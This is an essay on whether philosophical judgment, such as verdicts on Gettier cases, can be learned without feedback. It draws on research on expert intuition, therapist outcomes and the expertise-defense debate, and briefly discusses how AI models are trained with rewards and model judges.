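# Can Philosophical Judgment Be Learned Without Feedback?

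## What counts as philosophical judgment, and what is a learning signal?

Philosophical judgment is the ability to answer philosophical questions well, such as whether a person in a described situation knows something, whether an argument supports its conclusion, or which theory of free will is best supported. Philosophers disagree about whether training can produce this ability the way it produces good weather forecasters and chess players, who regularly and quickly find out whether they were right. Philosophers seldom get such feedback. Anyone who wants to train an AI system to do philosophy faces the same difficulty, because the system also needs some indication of success to improve.

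A famous example from the theory of knowledge shows what the ability involves. Smith and Jones have applied for the same job. The president of the company has assured Smith that Jones will get it, and Smith has counted ten coins in Jones's pocket. Smith believes the president, so he concludes that the man who will get the job has ten coins in his pocket. But Smith will get the job, and he too has ten coins in his pocket, though he has never checked. His conclusion is true and he has good reason to believe it, but does he know it?

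Gettier (1963), in *Is Justified True Belief Knowledge?*, answered that Smith clearly did not know the conclusion. It is true because of the coins in Smith's own pocket, but Smith based his belief on the coins in Jones's. Gettier aimed the example at a definition on which a person knows a proposition if and only if it is true, the person believes it, and the person is justified in believing it. Smith meets all three conditions and still lacks knowledge, so they are not enough.

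Epistemologists (philosophers who study knowledge) agree with him almost without exception that the definition has counterexamples, according to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *The Analysis of Knowledge* (2001, last revised January 2026). Whether people without philosophical training share the verdict is more contentious. Turri argues that they do, disputing experimental researchers who had reported otherwise.

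Despite their agreement about Smith, philosophers still disagree about how to analyse knowledge. *Philosophers on Philosophy* (Bourget and Chalmers 2023) reports a survey that 1,785 philosophers completed in 2020, about a thousand of whom answered a question on the analysis of knowledge. About 32% accepted or leaned toward an analysis other than justified true belief, 31% held that knowledge has no analysis, and 24% still favoured justified true belief. Those in the last group need not all think that Smith knows, since a defender of the old definition can instead raise the standard for justification until Smith fails to meet it. An earlier version of the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy entry traces this strategy to Roderick Chisholm.

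### The abilities within philosophical judgment

The verdict that Smith does not know is a *case judgment*, a verdict on a described situation. Researchers have studied case judgments more closely than any other part of philosophical judgment, but a person could judge cases like Smith's correctly every time and still be a poor philosopher in other respects.

Logic is one of those other respects. Smith reasoned validly from a false premise. If Jones will get the job and Jones has ten coins in his pocket, then the man who will get the job has ten coins in his pocket. It would be invalid to infer "Jones has ten coins" from "the man who will get the job has ten coins". Someone can find the invalid steps in an argument, and avoid objecting to the valid ones, without having an opinion about what knowledge is.

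Gettier constructed a case, which is harder than judging one. Finding a counterexample means seeing what a general claim permits and describing a situation that meets its conditions but lacks the thing being defined. Philosophers have made many attempts to find counterexamples since 1963. One natural repair to the definition was to add a fourth condition, that the person must not have inferred the belief from anything false. This deals with Gettier's case of Smith, who relied on a falsehood about Jones. But suppose James sees what looks like a dog in a field and believes that a dog is there. He is looking at a robot that nobody could tell from a real dog by sight, but a real dog is hidden a few feet away. James's belief is true and reasonable, and he seems not to have inferred it from anything, yet he appears to be right only by luck. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy gives this case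 as a reason why few accept the repair, along with a better-known one about Henry, who drives through a county full of fake barn fronts and happens to look at the only real barn.

Weighing rival theories takes a different kind of skill, because by this stage every candidate has something wrong with it. Robert Nozick proposed in 1981 that a known belief must be *sensitive*: if the proposition were false, the person would not believe it. This correctly rules out knowledge for Smith, who would have believed his conclusion even if his own pocket had been empty. But if a demon had removed George's hands and deceived him about it, George would still believe that this had not happened. So on Nozick's condition, an ordinary George with hands knows that he has them but does not know that he is not a demon's handless victim, and most epistemologists find that combination intolerable. Ernest Sosa suggested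 in 1999 that a belief must instead be *safe*, which roughly means that it is true in all nearby possible situations where the person holds it. If demons are a remote possibility, George's belief that he is not a victim is safe. But the condition is vague, because someone has to decide which situations count as nearby. Timothy Williamson has argued that we may have to decide whether a person knows something before we can decide whether the belief is safe, in which case safety cannot be used to define knowledge.

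No formula settles how much an absurd consequence should count against a theory, compared with a vague term. In *Building AIs that do human-like philosophy*, Carlsmith says that philosophers usually move back and forth between verdicts on cases and general principles. They give the verdicts real but limited weight, so a sufficiently attractive principle can overturn one, and they also count simplicity in a theory's favour. They hope to reach a *reflective equilibrium*, a state in which principles and verdicts fit together as well as possible. Carlsmith points out that two philosophers can follow this process and still endorse different results.

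Philosophical judgment also includes choosing questions worth asking. In the late twentieth century, many epistemologists looked for a condition that, added to justified true belief, would yield knowledge. No analysis won wide acceptance, and some philosophers, including Williamson, now reject the project. It is hard to judge whether the search was a poor choice, because the failed attempts produced ideas, such as safety, that philosophers still use. But someone who could have seen in 1965 which lines of work would be worth the effort would have had a valuable skill, quite different from the skill of judging whether Smith has knowledge.

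These abilities may not occur together in one person, and the same training may not improve them all. They also differ in how easily a learner can discover mistakes.

### Outcome, process and social feedback

A *learning signal* is information about whether an attempt was good, which a learner, human or machine, can use to improve the next one. These signals take several forms, and the differences matter a lot for philosophy.

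*Outcome feedback* is information about the result of a judgment, such as whether a patient recovers after a doctor prescribes a treatment. The philosopher Steve Clarke uses the example of a nurse who senses that a patient is about to have a heart attack. She later finds out whether the heart attack happens, and over many patients she can learn which of her hunches to trust. Bach, in *Why the Empirical Study of Non-Philosophical Expertise Does Not Undermine the Status...*, points out that the nurse gets this signal because she is predicting an event that anyone can later observe. Two philosophers with rival accounts of knowledge do not predict different events, so even if both watched everything that happens to Smith, neither would have a reason to give way.

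*Process feedback* concerns how the learner reached a conclusion. A logic teacher who writes "this does not follow" beside the third line of a proof is criticizing that step, and the conclusion may still be true. Process feedback can be available where outcome feedback is not, and it is sometimes more useful. Suppose somebody later tells Smith only that he was right that the man who got the job had ten coins in his pocket. Judged by outcome alone, Smith did well, and he has no reason to trust company presidents any less. To learn anything, he would need to hear that one of his premises was false.

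*Social feedback* is other people's reactions to a philosopher's work, such as a referee liking a paper, a seminar audience being unconvinced, or a colleague calling an example ingenious. Most of what philosophers hear about their work is social feedback. It can include process feedback, as when a referee identifies a step that fails and the author checks it and sees that the referee is right. It can also be mere approval, which may depend on fashion or on whether the referee already shared the author's view. An author who receives an acceptance letter without comments cannot easily tell what the approval depended on.

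A *feedback-poor domain* is a field in which practitioners seldom learn whether their judgments were correct. *Substitute feedback* is a response other than the correct answer, such as a referee's verdict, an objection, or agreement among peers. For some philosophical abilities, substitute feedback is close to being told the correct answer. A computer program can check whether a formal proof is valid, and anyone can check whether Smith's belief meets the three conditions of the old definition. But a student who judges that Smith does not know can compare that verdict mainly with other people's verdicts.

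### How an AI model learns

The AI systems that now write philosophy are mostly large language models, which learn in two broad stages. In the first, the model reads a huge amount of text and predicts which word or fragment of a word comes next. After each prediction, an automatic procedure slightly adjusts the model's parameters, the billions of numbers that determine its output, to make what the human author actually wrote more probable. The learning signal here is what somebody wrote, whether or not it was true. In the second stage, which usually includes a method called reinforcement learning, the model produces whole answers to questions or tasks, and each answer receives a score, the reward. The procedure then adjusts the parameters to make high-scoring answers more likely. The score may come from people who compare answers, from a *model judge* (another AI model that grades them),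 or from a program that checks the answer against a known solution or runs a test. Developers call a score from such a program a *verifiable reward*.

A verifiable reward for arithmetic takes one line of code. If the problem is 17 times 24, the program gives one point for 408 and none for any other answer. It can do this millions of times without a human present, and a persuasive argument for a wrong answer doesn't change the score.

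Now suppose the question is whether people have free will. In the survey by Bourget and Chalmers, 59% of respondents accepted or leaned toward compatibilism, the view that people can act freely even if earlier causes determine everything they do. Another 19% favoured libertarianism, the view that people have free will but would not if their actions were determined in this way. A further 11% held that there is no free will. A developer could write a program that awards a point for "compatibilism". The model would soon give that answer every time, but at best it would have learned what the majority thinks. The program would award the same point for a careful argument, a bad argument or no argument, and if the majority is wrong, it would reward the wrong answer.

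The developer could instead score the quality of the reasoning, but whoever or whatever judges it needs the very ability that the training is supposed to produce. For this reason Carlsmith, who works at the AI company Anthropic but writes in a personal capacity, places philosophy within "conceptual research", a wider class of work that experiments and formal methods cannot easily check. He adds that some questions, particularly in ethics, may have no objectively correct answer for a reward to match, a problem that arithmetic does not have. His example is whether it is acceptable to use pigs in medical experiments. People may still care a lot about how an AI system extends their moral ideas to such a case, and may want it to do so in a way they would endorse on reflection. The developer could treat that as a rough target, but nobody has a list of what people would endorse on reflection.

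### Two forms of the question

One doubt about philosophical judgment is whether a person or machine can learn it without access to the correct answers. The other is whether anyone could tell that they had learned it.

A person can learn from a signal even when no one can verify the judgment being learned. For example, a student might absorb a teacher's way of judging difficult cases, such as Henry and the barn. If the teacher's judgment is good, the student has learned something valuable, even though neither of them can demonstrate it. Conversely, when someone finally proves the answer to an old problem, observers can see who had judged it correctly beforehand, although those people had no answer to learn from at the time.

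Both forms appear in the debate over human philosophers. The *developmental challenge* is the objection that philosophy lacks the feedback by which expertise develops in other fields. Clarke concluded in 2013 that professional philosophers are very unlikely to have developed accurate intuitions, which is a claim about the skill itself. Jonathan Weinberg and three co-authors had drawn a more cautious conclusion about the evidence in 2010. They argued that there is no empirical support for the claim that philosophical training improves such judgments, so philosophers should stop appealing to that claim. This could be correct even if the training works. Bach thinks both arguments fail because they generalize from tasks, such as prediction, that differ from what philosophers do.

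The two forms of the question are harder to separate for an AI developer. Training and the later test both require a score for each answer. If the developer uses the same model judge for both, a high test score may show only that the system has learned to give answers that the judge rates highly.

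## When does practice produce trustworthy intuition?

Philosophers who press the developmental challenge take their standard of expertise from psychology, where two research traditions long gave opposite impressions of experienced professionals. Daniel Kahneman ran experiments in which people's intuitions went wrong, while Gary Klein studied professionals whose intuitions were remarkably good. In *Conditions for Intuitive Expertise*, Kahneman and Klein (2009) compared the evidence from both traditions. They had expected to disagree, but they agreed that people develop trustworthy intuitions when their subject is regular enough to learn and they have an adequate opportunity to learn it.

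### Firefighters, nurses and clinicians

Klein's tradition, *naturalistic decision making*, studies experienced people at work. In the 1980s he and two colleagues investigated how firefighting commanders make good decisions without time to compare options. Most commanders considered only one option, though the researchers had expected them to compare just two. They recognized the kind of fire, thought of a plausible action, and imagined carrying it out. If they foresaw a problem, they adjusted the plan, and if the problem could not be easily fixed, they moved on to the next most plausible action.

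Other researchers in this tradition interviewed nurses in a neonatal intensive care unit who could detect life-threatening infections before blood tests came back positive. The nurses could not at first explain how they did it. The researchers went through particular incidents with them and identified the signs the nurses were responding to. Some of these signs had not appeared in the medical literature, and a few were the opposite of the signs of infection in adults. Nurses at a different hospital confirmed the findings.

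Researchers in Kahneman's tradition, *heuristics and biases*, study the errors people make when they rely on mental shortcuts. The tradition goes back to 1954, when the psychologist Paul Meehl reviewed about 20 studies that compared predictions by people, mostly clinical psychologists, with predictions by simple statistical formulas, for outcomes such as academic success and violence. The formulas used only part of the information the clinicians had, but were more accurate in almost every case. In 2000, William Grove and four colleagues reviewed 136 studies. The formulas did better in 63 of them and the clinicians in 8, with no difference in the other 65.

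Kahneman ran into the problem himself in the 1950s, when he assessed candidates for officer training in the Israeli army. After watching and interviewing a candidate, he felt sure he could tell how well that person would do. Statistics from the training school showed that his assessments were nearly worthless as predictions, yet he felt just as sure about the next candidate. He called this feeling the *illusion of validity*.

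### Intuition as recognition

Kahneman and Klein took their account of intuition from research on chess, and used it to explain why practice helped the nurses but did so little for the clinicians. The Dutch psychologist Adriaan de Groot had asked chess players to think aloud while choosing a move. Masters quickly thought of a few very good moves, while novices considered more moves and often missed the best ones.

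In 1973, William Chase and Herbert Simon tested the memory of chess masters and novices. Masters who glanced at a position from a real game could reconstruct it much better than novices could, but when the pieces were placed at random, the masters did no better than anyone else (Larrick and Feiler, 2015, *Expertise in Decision Making*). The masters had learned the patterns that occur in real games, and Chase and Simon estimated that a master knows between 50,000 and 100,000 of them.

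Simon later generalized from chess to every kind of skilled intuition. A cue in the situation brings stored information to mind, and that information contains the answer. He wrote that "intuition is nothing more and nothing less than recognition." On this account, a nurse senses that a baby is ill in much the same way that a child sees that an animal is a dog. Both rely on cues that they learned from earlier cases but can't list.

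### Regularity and the opportunity to learn

If intuition is recognition, there must be something to recognize. *Environmental validity* is how reliably the cues available to a judge indicate the outcome being judged. It is high for judging whether a burning building will collapse, because there are probably early signs. It is close to zero for judging the future price of a particular share, because if public information reliably showed that the price would rise, buyers would already have pushed it up. Validity can be high even when outcomes are uncertain. Good poker players lose many hands, but players can learn which bets are better.

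The judge also needs an opportunity to learn the cues. Kahneman and Klein say this takes prolonged practice with rapid, unequivocal feedback. Their example of someone without that opportunity is a team of firefighters in a skyscraper whose structural supports have unexpectedly lost their heat shielding. The fire obeys the same physical laws as any other, but the firefighters have had no chance to learn how it behaves. Becoming a chess master takes an estimated 10,000 hours of practice, although Larrick and Feiler mention that some players have become grandmasters in about 3,000. Hours alone are not enough, since a tennis player who only plays beginners soon stops improving.

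Shanteau (1992), in *Competence in experts*, had already argued that the nature of the task explains much of the conflict between the two traditions. Researchers impressed by experts had mostly studied fields such as physics, where the objects of study stay the same, while those disappointed by them had mostly studied people who judge human behaviour, such as clinical psychologists. His review of the evidence sorted professions as follows.

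| Experienced practitioners did well | Experienced practitioners did poorly | Good at some tasks, poor at others |
|---|---|---|
| Livestock judges, astronomers, test pilots, soil judges, chess masters, physicists, mathematicians, accountants, grain inspectors, photo interpreters, insurance analysts | Stockbrokers, clinical psychologists, psychiatrists, college admissions officers, court judges, personnel selectors, intelligence analysts | Nurses, physicians, auditors |

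Philosophers do not appear in the table, and it is hard to guess where they would belong. Mathematicians did well although they do not forecast events, so a field can have reliable experts without outcomes like a patient's recovery. But a mathematician can usually find out whether a proof works. Court judges, who weigh arguments as philosophers do, did poorly.

Kahneman and Klein think that if researchers looked closely enough, they would find that people in most professions are skilled at some of their tasks but not others, which they call *fractionated expertise*. An auditor may be good at checking accounts receivable but much worse at spotting fraud. A philosopher could likewise be very good at finding invalid steps in arguments but no better than a beginner at choosing between theories. People who are skilled at one task may also carry their confidence over to tasks they have no skill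 in.

### When experience misleads

The psychologist Robin Hogarth calls a learning environment *kind* if it gives clear and immediate feedback. Weather forecasters, for example, find out within a day whether it rained as they predicted, and then try again. In a *wicked* environment, the feedback is late, ambiguous or distorted, and people can learn false things from it.

Hogarth's best-known example is a physician in the early twentieth century who often had a hunch that a patient was about to develop typhoid. He checked by feeling the patient's tongue, without washing his hands between patients. Many of them then developed typhoid because he had infected them. He received plenty of feedback, and all of it encouraged him to trust his hunches.

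A judge can also go wrong by seeing only some of the outcomes. In 1978 Hogarth and Hillel Einhorn discussed managers who learn how the people they hire perform, but never learn how the people they rejected would have performed. Suppose 100 people apply for jobs, and 80 of them would do well. A manager who picks 50 at random can expect about 40 good employees, and may well conclude from this 80% success rate that she is a good judge of applicants. About 40 of the 50 people she turned away would have done well too, but she never learns this. Her confidence could therefore grow every year for thirty years, even though she is picking at random.

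Larrick and Feiler describe a similar problem in retail. A shop manager can tell exactly how much customers wanted if there is stock left over, but if the shop sells out, the manager knows only that they wanted more than it had. In experiments by Feiler, Larrick and a colleague, people with this sort of feedback came to underestimate demand, even when the researchers had taught them the principles of managing stock and paid them to be accurate.

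Judges also cannot tell by introspection which of their intuitions to trust. Kahneman and Klein illustrate this with a puzzle. A bat and a ball together cost $1.10, and the bat costs a dollar more than the ball. How much does the ball cost? Almost everyone thinks of 10 cents, but then the bat would cost $1.10 and the total would be $1.20. The correct answer is 5 cents. About half of the students tested at universities such as MIT and Princeton got it wrong, as did about 90% at some less selective ones. The wrong answer comes to mind as easily as a correct one would. Kahneman and Klein add that people tend to feel confident when their information fits together well, even if it is sparse and poor. They therefore advise anyone assessing an intuition to ignore the judge's confidence and look at the environment and the judge's history of learning in it.

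That advice is slightly too strong, because confidence is sometimes informative. *A Meta-Analysis of Confidence and Judgment Accuracy in Clinical Decision Making* combined 36 studies of 1,485 clinicians and found a correlation of 0.15 between their confidence and their accuracy, so differences in confidence account for only about 2% of the variation in accuracy. Weather forecasters do far better. In one study from the 1970s, it rained about 90% of the time when they gave a 90% chance of rain. They had daily feedback on their stated probabilities, which philosophers do not have.

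### Therapists and political experts

Psychotherapists have long careers and see many patients, but they seldom learn whether a particular decision was right. *Do Psychotherapists Improve With Time and Experience?* (Goldberg, Rousmaniere and colleagues, 2016) followed 170 therapists at the counselling centre of a large American university. The records covered almost five years per therapist on average, and nearly eighteen for some. The therapists' 6,591 patients filled in a questionnaire about symptoms, relationships and daily functioning before each session, so the researchers could measure how much each patient improved.

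The therapy appeared to work. Patients improved by 0.94 standard deviations on average, which is similar to the results of clinical trials. But therapists did not, on average, get better with experience. With each additional year, the average improvement among a therapist's patients fell by 0.012 standard deviations, or roughly one fewer successful outcome for every 148 patients. This decline is tiny, and the lack of an average gain matters more. The decline remained after the researchers adjusted for how ill the patients were at the start, how long treatment lasted and how many patients each therapist was seeing. Results did improve over time for 67 of the 170 therapists, and slightly fewer patients of more experienced therapists dropped out in the first two sessions.

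*Does practice really make perfect?* (Germer, Weyrich and colleagues, 2022) repeated the study by Goldberg and colleagues with records from a large outpatient clinic at a German university, and largely found no association between experience and outcome.

These studies measured how patients fared, which depends on much besides the therapist's judgment. *The Meta-Analysis of Clinical Judgment Project* (Spengler, White and colleagues, 2009) examined judgment directly by combining studies of how accurately clinicians made diagnoses and other assessments. More experienced clinicians were more accurate by 0.12 standard deviations, which means that a randomly chosen clinician with more experience would judge better than one with less only about 53% of the time.

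Missing feedback does not fully explain this, because the therapists in the American study could look at their patients' scores at any time. A therapist can tell from a score whether a patient is improving or getting worse, but not which of the therapist's decisions made the difference or how the patient would have done with another approach. Advice from senior colleagues may not make up for this. Miller, Hubble and Chow (2018) describe a study of 175 therapists working under 23 supervisors, in which supervision did not contribute significantly to how clients fared.

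Deliberate effort to improve might work where experience alone does not, but the evidence conflicts. In *The role of deliberate practice in the development of highly effective psychotherapists*, Chow, Miller and colleagues (2015) reported that clients had better outcomes when their therapists spent more time improving their skills, but the analysis covered only 17 therapists. Janse and colleagues (2022) tried to replicate the result and found that the time therapists said they spent on learning did not predict their clients' outcomes.

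Experience also seems to bring little accuracy in political forecasting. Philip Tetlock collected long-term predictions about political and economic events from highly educated specialists, waited to see what happened, and published the results in 2005. According to Kahneman and Klein, the specialists were no better at long-term political forecasts than untrained newspaper readers. Larrick and Feiler say that political pundits are only marginally better than novices.

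Kahneman and Klein conclude that long-term political forecasts are impossible. They imagine that the three fertilized eggs that became Hitler, Stalin and Mao had been female. The twentieth century would have gone very differently, but nobody can say how. This is a good reason to expect long-term forecasts to fail, but Tetlock's result alone does not prove that they must fail. Political forecasters also receive their feedback late and can often argue about what it means, so they might do badly even if there were something to learn.

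### The lens model

A standard equation in research on judgment makes it easier to see how these two explanations differ. It belongs to a tradition founded by the psychologist Egon Brunswik. Suppose an admissions officer predicts students' university grades from their test scores, school marks and interview ratings. A researcher can fit one formula that predicts the students' actual grades from these three cues, and another that predicts the officer's judgments from the same cues. Each formula gives every cue a weight. In simplified form, the equation is:

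accuracy = G × Re × Rs

Accuracy is the correlation between the officer's predictions and the actual grades, where 1 is a perfect match and 0 is no relation. Re is how well the cues predict the outcome, which depends on the environment, not the officer. Rs is how consistently the officer uses the cues, so it is lower for an officer who would rate the same file differently on Monday and Friday. G is how well the officer's weights match the true ones, so it would be low for someone who weights interviews heavily when school marks matter more.

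If all three are 0.9, accuracy is 0.9 × 0.9 × 0.9, or about 0.73. If Re falls to 0.3 and the officer stays just as skilled, accuracy falls to about 0.24. Perfect weights and consistency would raise it only to 0.3. The simplified equation omits a term for useful information that the judge notices but the formulas don't include, such as a telling combination of cues. A judge who recognizes such patterns can be more accurate than these figures.

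The equation also helps explain an odd result that Lewis Goldberg published in 1970. He asked 29 clinicians to decide from personality test scores whether patients were psychotic or neurotic. He then built a formula for each clinician that imitated how that clinician used the scores. On new cases, the formulas were almost always more accurate than the clinicians they imitated. A formula has the same weights as its clinician but applies them the same way every time. In the example above, raising Rs from 0.9 to 1 would lift accuracy from 0.73 to 0.81.

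Suppose that the cues are excellent and the officer is consistent, but has never found out how any student did. Re and Rs are both 0.9, but G is only 0.3 because the officer has had no chance to correct the weights. Accuracy is again about 0.24. Someone who saw only that figure could not tell whether the grades were unpredictable or the officer had never learned to predict them. Tetlock's comparison of experts with novices leaves the same uncertainty. Testing other methods on the same information can reduce it. If a formula predicts well where the experts fail, they missed a regularity.

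### Irregularity and missing feedback need different remedies

When a subject is regular but its practitioners lack feedback, someone can try to supply that feedback. A company could track down the applicants it rejected and see how their careers went. Pilots practise emergencies in a simulator, where they can safely see the result of each mistake. James, Saxon and Barkham (2024), in *Transforming the Effectiveness and Equity of a Psychological Therapy Service*, describe a service in the English NHS that gave its therapists individual feedback. Patients' outcomes improved, but the service had made other changes first, so it is unclear how much of the improvement came from the feedback.

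People can also learn from others' mistakes. Larrick and Feiler point out that nobody has to discover poisonous mushrooms personally, because earlier people ate them and others took note. Medical students learn what thousands of studies have found before they see patients. Philosophy students likewise inherit centuries of arguments and objections. But a tradition can also pass on errors. Doctors accepted bloodletting for centuries while it harmed their patients, because nobody tested it properly.

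Practice and feedback do not help with a subject that has no regularities. Someone who guesses the results of ten thousand fair coin tosses, with instant feedback on each, will be no better at the end. If there are weak regularities, a formula may be able to exploit them, since it applies its weights consistently and people do not. Sometimes it is better to change the question. Financial analysts cannot reliably predict which shares will rise, but they can estimate what a company is worth given its earnings and the current market. If neither approach works, it is sensible to be less confident.

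In philosophy, it is difficult even to tell whether the problem is missing feedback or the lack of a learnable pattern. A researcher can estimate how predictable university grades are (Re) because the grades eventually arrive, but no later event reveals whether Smith had knowledge. If the features of such cases reliably indicate knowledge, philosophers might learn to recognize it, provided that criticism or some other substitute for feedback can correct their mistakes. If there is no fact about whether Smith knows, or if the facts follow no learnable pattern, better criticism will not make philosophers accurate judges.

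### Fast intuition and slow argument

Most of this research concerns judgments that come to mind quickly. The verdict that Smith lacks knowledge often comes quickly, but philosophers also spend months on a single argument, and it is less clear what the research implies about that work.

Slow reasoning can reveal a mistake even when no outcome is available. Anyone who doubts the 10-cent answer can add up the prices and see that it is wrong. Similarly, a philosopher who finds a definition obvious can search for a counterexample. In the first study in Kahneman's tradition, he and Amos Tversky asked experts in statistics, including two who had written textbooks, how many participants various experiments would need. The experts' intuitive answers were poor even though they knew the relevant rules, and Kahneman and Tversky advised researchers to calculate the number instead of trusting their intuition.

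The statisticians, however, could use a formula instead of intuition, and philosophers often have none. An argument about knowledge usually depends at some point on a verdict about a case, or on a sense that one theory's faults are worse than another's. If those judgments are unreliable, even careful reasoning from them can lead to a false conclusion. Klein's firefighters also deliberated by imagining how a plan would go, but they had learned from real fires what to imagine.

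Larrick and Feiler warn against treating good reasoning as proof of expertise, since an astrologer can reason consistently and eloquently about the stars and still be wrong about people. The warning applies to some extent to reflective equilibrium, in which a philosopher adjusts principles and verdicts until they fit together. If Kahneman and Klein are right that people feel confident when their information is consistent, then a philosopher who achieves this fit will probably feel confident whether or not the original verdicts were correct.

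## What feedback does philosophy give its practitioners?

Philosophers test theories against verdicts like the one about Smith, so it matters whether anything corrects those verdicts. Since 2001, experimenters have asked students about such cases and reported that their answers change with irrelevant factors, such as the order of the cases. Many philosophers replied that students are beginners and that trained philosophers would not make the same mistakes. Whether this reply is justified depends partly on what happens when philosophers in training get a case wrong.

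### The expertise defense

The reply about beginners is the *expertise defense*. It can be set out in three steps:

1. Experiments have found that irrelevant factors influence the case judgments of people without philosophical training.
2. Philosophical training protects people's case judgments from such influences.
3. So the experiments give little reason to distrust the case judgments of trained philosophers.

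Defenders often support step 2 by comparing philosophers to physicists. They argue that students' mistakes about knowledge shouldn't count against philosophers, just as untrained people's mistakes about physics don't make anyone distrust physicists.

Weinberg, Gonnerman and colleagues (2010), in *Are philosophers expert intuiters?*, replied that step 2 is an empirical claim, and that its defenders had not supported it. Their argument runs roughly as follows:

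1. The expertise defense works only if training gives philosophers enough protection from these mistakes.
2. We cannot simply assume that it does, because people are poor judges of who will develop expertise and under what circumstances.
3. None of the most promising accounts of what philosophers gain from training gives us good reason to believe it either.
4. So philosophers should not rely on the expertise defense without better evidence.

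Step 3 covers three accounts. Philosophers might have better concepts than other people, they might have mastered established theories that they apply to new cases, or they might just be practised at thinking about imaginary situations. But better concepts and theories have to come from somewhere. As Bach reports the argument, Weinberg and his co-authors looked for anything in philosophical training that resembles what chess players, meteorologists and livestock judges get, which is a huge number of cases with a clear and quick verdict on each. They did not find it. They allow a few exceptions, including the distinction between using a word and mentioning it. (Cats have four legs, but "cats" has four letters.)

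### From unproven feedback to absent feedback

Clarke turned this into a stronger argument in 2013, and gave the developmental challenge its name:

1. In every field examined so far where professionals have acquired accurate intuitions, they had clear, reliable and timely feedback.
2. Philosophers have no such feedback on their intuitions.
3. So it is very unlikely that professional philosophers have acquired accurate intuitions.

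Clarke's second premise is new. He claims that philosophers do not get good feedback, because nobody can directly observe what knowledge is or what morality demands. Weinberg and his co-authors had claimed only that nobody has shown that philosophers get it. Clarke recommends that philosophers avoid using intuitions as evidence, but the extra premise gives him more to prove.

Jesper Ryberg's argument, also from 2013, concerns moral philosophers:

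1. Mathematicians and chess players have good intuitions because they have often found out which of their intuitions led to a valid proof or a won game.
2. Moral philosophers have had many moral intuitions, but it is much less plausible that they have found out which ones led to correct moral answers.
3. So the analogy with mathematics and chess gives us no reason to trust their intuitions more than other people's.

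Ryberg calls a standard of success, such as winning the game, a "quality parameter". He is closer to Weinberg than to Clarke, since he mainly doubts that anyone has grounds for assuming expertise. He adds a reason why such grounds are hard to find. A moral philosopher could receive a thousand comments a day on her views about eating meat and still not learn which views were correct, unless the commenters already knew.

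Andow (2015), in *Expecting moral philosophers to be reliable*, rejects Ryberg's second premise and argues that philosophers receive enough feedback about the quality of their intuitions. Rini (2013), in *Analogies, Moral Intuitions, and the Expertise Defence*, accepts that Ryberg may have weakened the analogy with mathematics, but argues that analogies with other fields, such as physics, escape his objection. Physicists may lack a standard of success as simple as checkmate, but they can run experiments, so anyone who defends philosophers' expertise by comparing them with physicists still has to explain what takes the place of experiments in philosophy.

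### Who has to provide the evidence?

Clarke thinks the burden of proof falls on defenders of expertise. Every professional philosopher was once a beginner, so anyone who believes that professionals have reliable intuitions and beginners don't should explain how their intuitions improved. Timothy Williamson argued in 2011 that the burden falls on the critics instead. His view has some merit, because people usually get better at what they train for, and philosophers would lose a lot if they gave up an established method because of a suspicion.

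Neither starting point is obviously right. Experienced people did poorly in several of the professions that Shanteau reviewed, so long training in a profession is not much evidence that its members judge well. The burden of proof also depends on the claim. Williamson is right that anyone who says philosophers make the same mistakes as the students in the experiments needs evidence beyond those experiments. Clarke's claim that philosophers' intuitions are probably inaccurate needs evidence for the same reason. But Weinberg and his co-authors object only to philosophers claiming to be protected from such mistakes when nobody has demonstrated that they are. Pointing out that nobody has disproved this protection does not answer the objection.

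Defenders could also make a weaker claim, suggested by both Williamson and Michael Devitt, that philosophers' intuitions may be better in general even if irrelevant factors influence them as much as anyone's. Chess masters who have just worked on an unrelated problem often miss the correct solution to the next one, yet they understand chess far better than novices do. Buckwalter, in *Intuition Fail*, similarly argues that some of the evidence against philosophers may only reflect the known limits of genuine expertise. This is a good reply to someone who infers from a bias that there is no skill, but it does not answer the developmental challenge. Chess masters acquired their skill by winning and losing games, and defenders still have to explain how philosophers acquired theirs.

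### Does the evidence from other professions apply?

Clarke's argument generalizes from professions that psychologists have studied to one that they have not. Bach thinks the generalization fails, for reasons that can be put like this:

1. The studies that link skill to direct feedback mostly concern predicting events, intervening in them, or sorting things into existing categories.
2. In these tasks, success means getting an observable result or following a fixed rule, so useful feedback has to come from the result or the rule.
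3. Most philosophical work consists of forming general theories, and success at that is something different.
4. So the studies do not show that philosophers need the same kind of feedback.

In a sorting experiment cited by the psychologist Robyn Dawes, the experimenter has a rule in mind, such as "blue triangles go to the left", and participants try to discover it by sorting cards. Those who hear "correct" or "incorrect" after each card can work out the rule, while those who hear nothing struggle. Bach accepts the result but thinks that philosophers ask which categories are worth having and what explains them, rather than guessing how someone else sorts cards.

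That is a fair description of work on theories, but it badly fits the case judgments that the expertise defense is supposed to protect. A person who decides whether Smith knows is sorting a situation into a category that existed before any theory of knowledge. Bach could reply that philosophers' verdicts often express theories they have absorbed, so better theories would produce better verdicts. But philosophers also use verdicts to test theories, and a verdict that comes from a theory provides little independent support for it.

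Bach also objects that many studies compare experts with statistical formulas rather than with novices. A formula with three variables (previous convictions, type of offence and violations of prison rules) predicted reoffending better than the four-step procedure Pennsylvania parole officials used to decide which prisoners to release. But experts can lose to a formula and still beat novices, as some professional stock pickers have done. Somebody also had to know which variables to put in the formula, and most philosophical debates are closer to the stage of working that out. These are good points, but they apply to only part of the evidence. The therapists who did not improve with experience were compared with their own earlier results, and Tetlock's political specialists did no better than newspaper readers.

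Bach's remaining evidence comes from tasks that experts do well without direct feedback. In a 1972 study by Hillel Einhorn, doctors examined biopsies from 193 patients with Hodgkin's disease, recorded particular features of each, and rated how severe the disease was overall. All the patients later died. The doctors' overall ratings did not predict how long patients had survived, but the features they had recorded did when Einhorn put them into a formula. So the doctors knew what to look for, even though they could not combine those features into a good prediction. Bach suggests that philosophers have a similar skill when they decide, for example, whether quantum theory is relevant to free will.

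Einhorn could establish that the doctors had chosen useful features only because he knew when the patients had died. Nobody has a list of true philosophical theories against which to check philosophers' sense of what is relevant. The doctors' profession had also been observing the course of diseases for a long time. Bach's other examples raise the same difficulty. Stock analysts who are good at judging what a chief executive's death means for a company can see what happens to the share price, and fire commanders who imagine a rescue have been to real fires. These people may lack good feedback on a particular task, but they still see outcomes. Bach claims only that feedback need not come from observing events, not that philosophers could become experts with no feedback at all.

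### Can philosophers recognize success?

If the feedback comes from somewhere else, philosophers must be able to recognize it. A chess player who thought the aim was to be checkmated would learn nothing useful from ten thousand games. Bach, in *In Defence of Armchair Expertise*, argues that philosophy differs most from political forecasting in this respect. A forecaster who predicts lasting peace knows that a world war would prove the prediction wrong, and the only difficulty is that the feedback comes late. Two philosophers who disagree about whether the mind is physical may not agree on what would show that one of them was wrong.

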